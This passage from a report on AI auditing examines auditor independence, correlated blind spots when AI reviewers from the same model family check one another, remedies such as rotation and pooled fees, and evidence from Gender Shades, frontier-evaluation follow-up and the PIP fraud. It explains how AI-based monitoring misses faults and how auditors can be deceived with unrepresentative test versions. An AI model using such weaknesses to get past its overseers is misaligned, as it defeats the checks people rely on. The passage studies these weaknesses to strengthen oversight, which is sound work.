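| 3 | A third party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | No shared AI components, and a separate route to the data | Only someone who broke into the protected hardware that produces the records |

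Suppose a regulator appoints and pays an auditor, who then uses the company's own model to review the AI's account of its own behaviour. The audit gets a 3 for who appoints and pays the auditor, a 0 for the model used in the review and a 0 for the evidence reviewed, so its overall grade is 0. Ghanem and Al-Bander use the lowest grade because someone who wants an undeserved good report only has to exploit the weakest point. New York City's definition of an independent auditor covers only the first of these criteria.

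Shared blind spots can do a lot of damage even when each reviewer is fairly good. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of faults. If their mistakes are independent, they both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

where p is the share that each one misses. With p = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, this is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.12. Of every 100 faults, 12 now get past both reviewers instead of four. At a correlation of 1, they miss exactly the same 20 faults and the second reviewer adds nothing.

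Adding more reviewers of the same kind helps surprisingly little. If n reviewers all have a correlation of ρ with one another, they are worth about as much as this number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten AI auditors with a correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.8 independent auditors (10 / 5.5), and a thousand count as fewer than two.

Buying models from several vendors may not make AI auditors independent. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided only as much information as roughly two independent judges, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. Those judges were grading text, not auditing companies, so the correlation in an audit could be higher or lower.

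Ghanem and Al-Bander also use a model, not measurements, to estimate how many faults different audits would catch. In one example, a company's internal audit team uses a second AI agent from the same model family to check the first. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that each agent misses 10% of faults, that 90% of those misses have a shared cause, and that the team reports 60% of what the second agent finds. The second agent then catches only 9.9% of the faults the first one missed, and 0.6 × 9.9% = 5.9% reach the report. With the other values they consider, the result ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%.

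Hiring an outsider may not always be the best use of money. In the model, an external firm that uses the company's own AI model family catches 8.9% of the missed faults in its worst category, while an internal team with different technology and well-protected records catches 51.6%. But this ranking depends on assuming that an internal team reports 60% of what it finds. In Gujarat, even outside auditors concealed most violations when the plants they audited paid them.

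The overall grade, which is the lowest of an auditor's three grades, can also mislead. The internal team with different technology scores 1, 3 and 3, so its overall grade is 1. An auditor that scores 2 on all three gets an overall grade of 2 but catches only 45.8% of missed faults in its worst categories. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish all three grades along with the overall grade.

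On this scale, the AI part of METR's Hugging Face inquiry would get a low grade for shared components, because METR used a model from the family it was investigating. Human reviewers share none of the model's components, so they can make up for this by repeating the most important checks without AI.

### Disclosure, cooling-off periods and rotation

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. Desai wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships before they start and to document how they manage conflicts. Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's four assessors, describes its conflict-of-interest policy in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). METR's statements about redactions are also useful because they vary. In its early 2026 report on four developers, METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no redacted information was important to its conclusions,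 whereas its November statement was a clear warning to be more careful.

Disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it, and can make advice more biased. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes an experiment in which volunteers estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. Those who had to disclose this gave more inflated advice than those who did not, and the volunteers did not discount it enough. Estimating the value of coins is very different from auditing an AI system, but the result is a reason not to rely on disclosure alone.

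*Cooling-off periods* are meant to keep job offers from influencing auditors. American law bars an accounting firm from auditing a public company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked for that firm on the company's audit within the previous year. California dropped a similar 12-month rule from its law on AI auditors. A strict rule could discourage specialists from becoming auditors, because the companies they examine are also the main employers in their field. A six-month period for people who led an audit might be a reasonable start, along with a public record of later job moves.

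Rotation limits friendships between auditors and clients. If the $40,000 auditor knows that it must hand over to a rival after the current year, it has no renewal to protect, and it knows the rival may expose its mistakes. But a new auditor needs time to learn how a company works. Because so few organisations are experienced, frontier AI developers could rotate individuals more easily than whole firms. METR could replace two of its six evaluators at Anthropic every six months, so that nobody stayed longer than 18 months and the team never lost all its knowledge at once.

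### Changing who pays and who appoints

Pooled fees have the strongest evidence of any remedy, though they were tested in Gujarat only in combination with other changes. Suppose 200 vendors of hiring software each pay $30,000 a year into a fund, for a total of $6 million. Setting aside 5% would pay for 50 back-checks at $6,000 each, so each audit would have a one-in-four chance of being repeated by someone else. Vendors would pay about as much as before, but an auditor could no longer win business by being lenient.

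A pool does little to make auditors independent if vendors can still choose their auditor, because the auditor's income would still depend on pleasing them. Someone else has to appoint the auditor. The EU has moved toward this by letting the Commission assign a notified body to certain AI systems while the provider pays. For hiring tools, a regulator could pick the auditor at random from a list of qualified firms.

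Officials who appoint auditors may know less about AI than the companies do, or may favour a firm with political connections. Random selection reduces favouritism but could give a difficult audit to an unsuitable firm. For audits of frontier AI, a regulator could instead choose between two or three qualified teams and publish its reasons. The auditor would also need a legal right of access, because an appointed auditor whom the company can turn away is hardly more independent than one the company hired.

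### An overseer for auditors

The United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The board inspects the firms that audit public companies, including the largest firms every year, and can fine them or bar them from this work. Fees from public companies and brokers cover most of its costs. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, but the auditors know that an inspector may review their audits.

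*Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares auditors in foreign countries that admitted the board's inspectors with auditors in countries that kept them out. Auditors who could be inspected were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. Countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways, so the study is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment. It is still encouraging that the prospect of an inspection seems to have improved audits without any change in who paid for them.

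An overseer of AI auditors would need similar evidence to inspect. Auditors would have to keep their evidence, including the exact version of the model they tested, so that someone could repeat the decisive tests a year later. Inspectors would also need agreed criteria for deciding whether an auditor had done enough. Some of these criteria exist for hiring audits, but frontier audits mostly lack them. California has some of an overseer's powers, since it can remove auditors from its register for misconduct, but it has no programme of routine inspections.

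Inspectors would have to examine the auditors' software as well as their finances. Ghanem and Al-Bander report that the UK's accounting watchdog reviewed the six largest audit firms and found that none formally monitored how its automated tools affected audit quality. A firm that doesn't monitor this is unlikely to know whether its AI misses the same problems as its client's AI.

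## Whether audits and certificates make AI systems safer or fairer

A careful independent audit can still change nothing if the company ignores the report and nobody else reads it. An audit can succeed in four ways, and evidence that it succeeded in one is often weak evidence that it succeeded in the others.

| Outcome | Example with a hiring tool | What a researcher would have to measure |
|---|---|---|
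| Faults found | The auditor discovers that the tool ranks people who took parental leave lower | The share of real faults that auditors catch |
| Faults fixed | The vendor changes the scoring | Results of the same test before and after the audit |
| Harm reduced | Fewer parents lose interviews they should have had | What happens to applicants, compared with applicants to similar employers whose tools had no audit |
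| Better decisions | An employer reads the report and buys a fairer tool | What buyers choose with and without the report |

These outcomes don't have to come in order. An employer might drop the tool after a bad report, which could help applicants even if the vendor fixes nothing. Or a vendor might fix the fault in a new version that most customers never install.

### The Gender Shades audit and its follow-up

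The best-known evidence that an audit led companies to fix a fault comes from *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit of commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. The researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested the software on portraits of members of parliament, with roughly equal numbers of men and women and of lighter and darker skin tones. Products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells Face++, all made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

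Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies their paper in December 2017 with the company names removed, and published the names in February 2018. Buolamwini and Raji repeated the test in August 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

| Company | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap between best and worst group, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
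| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Face++ | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |

IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the paper, and the other two companies took about 190 days. Buolamwini and Raji also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. Amazon's software misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%.

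This is strong evidence that the three companies reduced the fault. The researchers used the same photographs both times and had not shared them with any company, so nobody could have trained a product on them.

It is less certain that the audit caused the improvement. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have started out worse and improved just as much as the companies the audit named. The named companies may have been planning updates anyway. Most of the improvement was for darker-skinned women, as you'd expect if the companies were responding to the audit, but the software already made almost no mistakes on lighter-skinned men, so it had little room to improve there. However, Microsoft described changing its training data and tests to make its software work equally well across skin tones, which makes a coincidence less likely.

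The results for Amazon and Kairos suggest that a public audit mainly affects the companies it names. Both could have read about the problem in the newspapers six months earlier. Buolamwini and Raji think naming several competitors at once helped, because each knew the others might improve first.

The follow-up tested the products on politicians' portraits, where a wrong guess hurts nobody. To measure harm, researchers would have had to find out what happened to people whose faces the products analysed in real use. Better accuracy could even increase some harms if it persuaded more police forces to buy face analysis software.

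### Which kinds of audit lead to changes

In *AI auditing* (2024), Birhane, Steed and colleagues looked for the effects of audits across the whole field. They collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and examined audits by journalists, civil society groups, governments, law firms, consultancies and companies. They counted any independent assessment meant to hold someone accountable as an audit, even if it had no formal criteria.

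They found only some of these audits led to changes. The effects of academic audits were often unclear, and many researchers did not ask for changes. Among studies of particular products or models, 32.5% of abstracts contained some form of the word "bias", but only 14% contained "accountability".

Journalists had the most impact. Their investigations helped end a liver transplant allocation system that favoured rich patients in cities. Civil society groups also had some clear successes, often in court. In Idaho, the American Civil Liberties Union obtained an injunction that stopped an algorithm from cutting support for people with developmental disabilities. These are among the few cases that come close to showing reduced harm, because changing the system directly affected what patients or claimants received.

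The UK's Information Commissioner's Office fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data. The fine shows that the regulator acted on a finding, but researchers would still have to check whether TikTok then changed how it treated children's data.

Birhane and colleagues mostly could not find any effects of audits by consultancies and commercial law firms, partly because the work is confidential. They also report that HireVue, which advertised its audit by ORCAA as proof of fairness, announced changes only after a privacy group had filed a formal complaint with the Federal Trade Commission. Those changes included an end to facial analysis, but the audit can't be given much of the credit for them.

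Birhane and colleagues conclude that the timing of an audit and the type of auditor matter less than its goals, scope and communication. Audits tended to have more effect when they named a specific target and made specific demands. For example, an auditor who asks a vendor to stop penalising gaps in employment by March can check in April whether it has, while a request to "improve fairness" gives the vendor little guidance.

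The review can't show how often each kind of audit works, because the researchers chose prominent organisations as examples and relied on published accounts of what followed. If two of a newspaper's 50 investigations led to a change of law, while a consultancy privately got 20 of its 50 clients to fix their software, the newspaper would look more effective in a review of public documents.

### What auditors think is missing

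Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini asked people in the field about this question for *Who Audits the Auditors?*, which the Algorithmic Justice League presented at a conference in June 2022. They listed 438 individuals and 189 organisations involved in AI audits or closely related work, surveyed 152 people and interviewed ten leading practitioners.

A survey like this can show what auditors do and what obstacles they face, but not whether their audits help anyone. Auditors have a professional interest in believing that their audits help, and they may never learn what a client did after the final meeting.

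Several of the recommendations by Costanza-Chock and colleagues would produce the missing evidence. They wanted companies to disclose key audit findings so that other experts could review them, and to tell people when an algorithm is making decisions about them. They also wanted a standard way to report harm. Researchers could then compare complaints about audited and unaudited products, although they would have to adjust for how many people use each one.

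### What AI developers did about the findings

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published in November 2026, is the largest recent study of what happens after an evaluation, and its results are discouraging. It covers 449 reports on frontier models by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. The researchers, led by Stephen Casper, extracted 1,120 findings published between March 2023 and August 2026.

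The researchers classified 211 findings as adverse, meaning that each concerned an identifiable model or developer and might pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own published safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if the company documented a particular measure, such as a new safeguard or restricted access, and explicitly linked it to the finding.

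Developers may have fixed some of the 154 serious problems (86% of the total) without announcing it, or announced a fix without crediting the people who found the fault. If they fixed half of the 154, they fixed 102 of the 179 problems in total, or 57%. If they fixed none, the figure is 14%. Public information, which is all the study had, isn't enough to determine how many they fixed.

That is still a serious weakness, because customers and governments can't account for a fix they don't know about. The researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those 40 involved binding action. So there is some evidence that the reports informed decisions, but very little that they led to enforceable ones.

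The study also has no comparison group of similar faults that no outsider reported, so it can't show whether the evaluations led developers to fix problems sooner. Many of the reports were evaluations rather than audits, and may have involved no arrangement with the company for following up.

More access for evaluators would not necessarily solve this. Charnock and colleagues discuss an option for assessors inside AI companies: publishing only the developer's name and the purpose and dates of the review. This protects secrets and may encourage developers to let assessors in. But they acknowledge that outsiders would not learn what the assessors found or be able to judge whether the developer had dealt with it.

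Better records could help researchers distinguish improvements in an organisation's procedures from improvements in its products. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) describes a prototype method with a rubric that covers both the maturity of an organisation's process and the quality of the outcomes. If assessors applied it again a year later, they might find that a vendor's process had improved a lot but its tool still made the same mistakes.

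### What older certificates achieved

ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023, and there does not yet seem to be a study of whether certification under it makes AI safer or fairer. Researchers have studied older standards of the same kind for much longer, including ISO 9001 for quality management and ISO 14001 for environmental management.

The main difficulty in measuring the effect of certification is that better companies may be more likely to seek it. Suppose certified factories have three injuries a year per 100 workers and uncertified ones have five, but the rates were 3.2 and 5.1 before the first group was certified. The certified factories improved by 0.2 and the others by 0.1, so certification can account for only about 0.1 of the two-injury difference. This estimate assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

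In *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), Levine and Toffel matched companies in California that adopted ISO 9001 with similar companies that did not. Their sample had nearly 1,000 companies. The adopters were much more likely to survive, and their sales, employment and wages grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

Matching can't remove every difference between certified and uncertified companies. A company whose managers expect it to grow may get certified because large customers demand it, and then grow for the reasons they foresaw. Still, certification seems to have helped business but done little for safety. This pattern is plausible because the standard is about meeting customers' requirements and was not mainly designed to improve safety.

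The evidence on ISO 14001 is more encouraging because researchers measured what the standard was meant to change. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Potoski and Prakash studied more than 3,000 American facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after the researchers accounted for past emissions, past compliance and the decision to seek certification.

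King and Lenox found the opposite in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), a study of Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's voluntary programme. Its members improved more slowly than companies that had not joined. At the time, members did not need outside certification and had little reason to fear expulsion. The two programmes also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that outside audits made the difference. It does fit the view that a voluntary programme without outside checks can attract companies that mainly want the reputation.

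These studies suggest that ISO/IEC 42001 could improve how companies manage AI. They are weaker evidence about fairness, because effects on fairness are harder to see than emissions. A factory's managers can read its emissions on a meter, and the Clean Air Act limits those emissions. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate might not measure how its AI tool treats different groups unless its own policy or another rule requires it.

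### The PIP breast implants

A certificate failed to protect people in the well-known case of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that sold silicone breast implants with a CE mark. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had assessed PIP's quality system and its design documents, which specified an approved medical silicone. PIP filled many of the implants with a cheaper industrial silicone instead.

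According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's 2017 judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, the notified body visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. It never inspected the company's business records or had the implants tested. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the auditors arrived and showed them documents that looked correct.

The fraud came to light after surgeons noticed that unusually many implants were rupturing. French inspectors found the unapproved silicone at the factory in March 2010. By then, hundreds of thousands of women in dozens of countries had received PIP implants. An expert group led by Bruce Keogh, the medical director of England's health service, concluded in 2012 that these implants were about two to six times as likely to rupture as others. The group found no evidence of a significant long-term risk to health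 from the silicone, but many women had surgery to remove the implants.

A French court convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud in 2013. The EU court ruled that the auditors, known as notified bodies, had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, they had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil their obligations. French courts disagreed about whether PIP's auditor, TÜV Rheinland, was liable. In 2021 the Paris court of appeal found that it had been negligent.

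An auditor could have found the fraud without advanced technology. Suppose a company makes 100,000 implants a year, each with 300 millilitres of silicone, so it needs 30,000 litres. If its invoices show that it bought only 10,000 litres of the approved silicone, the other 20,000 litres must have come from somewhere else. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar check on how an AI developer uses its chips.

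The auditors had examined the company's description of its product, which was fine. An AI vendor could deceive its auditors in the same way by giving them careful test results for one version of a model while customers use another. Auditors who read only the vendor's documents would miss this. To catch it, they would have to test the product through an ordinary customer account or compare the test records with logs from real use.

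Fraud on this scale is rare, and most companies that pass a document audit are not hiding anything. But people rely on certificates partly to protect them from the few that are. The EU has since tightened its rules, and its 2017 regulation on medical devices requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers of devices like these unannounced at least once every five years and test product samples.

### Can a weak audit be worse than none?

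Surgeons and patients had relied on PIP's CE mark, which raises the possibility that a weak audit does more harm than no audit. Critics use the term *audit-washing* for audits that make a company look accountable when it is not. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) describes audit-washing as a way for powerful interests to create the impression of accountability, and Birhane and colleagues report similar warnings from researchers who study audits.

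A simple example shows when a weak audit would make things worse. Suppose 20 of 100 hiring tools have a serious fault, and that employers who run their own checks find half of them. Without an audit, ten faulty tools get through. Now suppose an audit catches only four of the 20:

- If employers keep checking as before, they find half of the remaining 16, and eight faulty tools get through.
- If employers trust the certificate and stop checking, all 16 get through.

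The same audit can help or do harm, depending on whether it finds more faults than the checks people give up because of it. A small employer that never checked anything loses little by trusting a weak certificate, but a regulator that cancels its own inspections because of one could lose a lot.

*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluation organisations move the burden of proof away from frontier AI companies. The post holds that caution is warranted because experts disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause human extinction and how to prevent it. If evaluators have to show that a model is dangerous before anyone acts, the developer can keep going whenever the evaluators fail to find proof, even if they had only a week to look.

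This is a good objection to voluntary evaluations with no agreed consequences, but it applies less when a company needs a favourable conclusion before it can sell its product. When a notified body assesses a system under the EU's AI Act, the provider has to supply the evidence and cannot market the system without a certificate. Who bears the burden of proof therefore depends on whether the product can be sold when the evidence is inconclusive, and an outside evaluator can work under either rule.

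### The case for imperfect early audits

Defenders of early audits reply that nobody can build a profession without practice. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, by Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, argues that other assurance professions developed through decades of experience and did not start from a finished design. *Ecosystem Requirements*, by the American agency NTIA, cites research on sectors such as aviation and pharmaceuticals that strongly supports training, standards and accreditation for outside AI auditors. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025), much AI assurance is still fragmented and ad hoc, and supporters think a formal profession would help.

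New York's bias audits provide some support for this view. Few employers published one, but those that did gave researchers enough data to identify faults in the law's definitions and calculations that lawmakers elsewhere can now avoid.

The historical argument is weaker than it first appears, however. Fathom itself notes that other fields usually built their assurance systems in response to market failures and crises. After the crash of 1929, for instance, American investors had lost money and could see that something was wrong, and Congress changed financial auditing with the securities laws of 1933 and 1934. A rejected job applicant usually can't tell that a hiring tool has failed, so poor AI audits could continue for a long time without causing a noticeable crisis. Auditors also learn little from a mistake if the report is confidential and nobody checks it later.

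Both sides make predictions that researchers could test:

| Question | If early audits build skill | If they mostly create false trust |
|---|---|---|
| How many deliberately planted faults do auditors find? | More each year | About the same each year |
| What happens to the criteria? | They become stricter and more specific after failures | Vendors move to the most lenient scheme |
| Do audited products cause less harm than similar unaudited ones? | Increasingly, yes | No, although nearly all of them pass |
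| What do buyers do after seeing a certificate? | They ask better questions | They stop testing products themselves |

The last question, whether certificates create false trust, would be the cheapest to study. Researchers could show purchasing managers the same hiring tool with no certificate, a bare certificate, or a full report that lists the tool's failures, then record how many in each group asked for a trial before buying. If managers who saw the bare certificate asked less often than those who saw no certificate, that would be direct evidence of false trust.

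A regulator could measure whether audits reduce harm by phasing in a new audit requirement. It might choose 200 of 400 vendors at random to start a year early, much as researchers in Gujarat randomly assigned factories to new audit rules. Independent testers would then examine all 400 tools. If 20% of the unaudited tools but only 10% of the audited ones had a serious fault, the difference would be about 2.8 standard errors, which chance alone would rarely produce. This would be hard for frontier AI, because there are too few developers to compare.

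### Conditions for an effective assessment

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) warned in September 2026 that a poorly built system of outside assessment could overlook the most important causes of risk or neglect the harms that affect people most. CDT cites as a failure New York's hiring law, whose scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully.

For an assessment to be useful, assessors must therefore first choose the right subject, which is partly a technical problem. A companion piece, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), explains that building an evaluation that reliably measures what assessors want to know is notoriously difficult. Assessors also have to predict how people will use or misuse a system in different places, and experts disagree about which risks matter most. People who have experienced a harm can help. For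 example, rejected applicants with disabilities might know that a timed video interview caused them trouble, while an auditor with only a table of impact ratios would have no reason to look for the problem.

Someone also has to be responsible for acting on the results. The Belfer Center researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They recommend formal arrangements for access, company responses, fixes, verification and follow-up. The vendor of a hiring tool, for example, might have 30 days to answer each finding and 90 days to fix the fault. The auditor would then repeat the test that exposed the fault and publish the new result next to the old one. Outsiders would no longer have to guess how many faults companies fix without telling anyone.

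Finally, the audits themselves need to be checked. Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public assessments of the quality of audits and auditors. They also want auditors to choose their own measures and keep their criteria from companies that might train a model to pass. AI companies would have the same conflict of interest when paying for these assessments as when paying for audits, so a fund with several kinds of donors would be safer.
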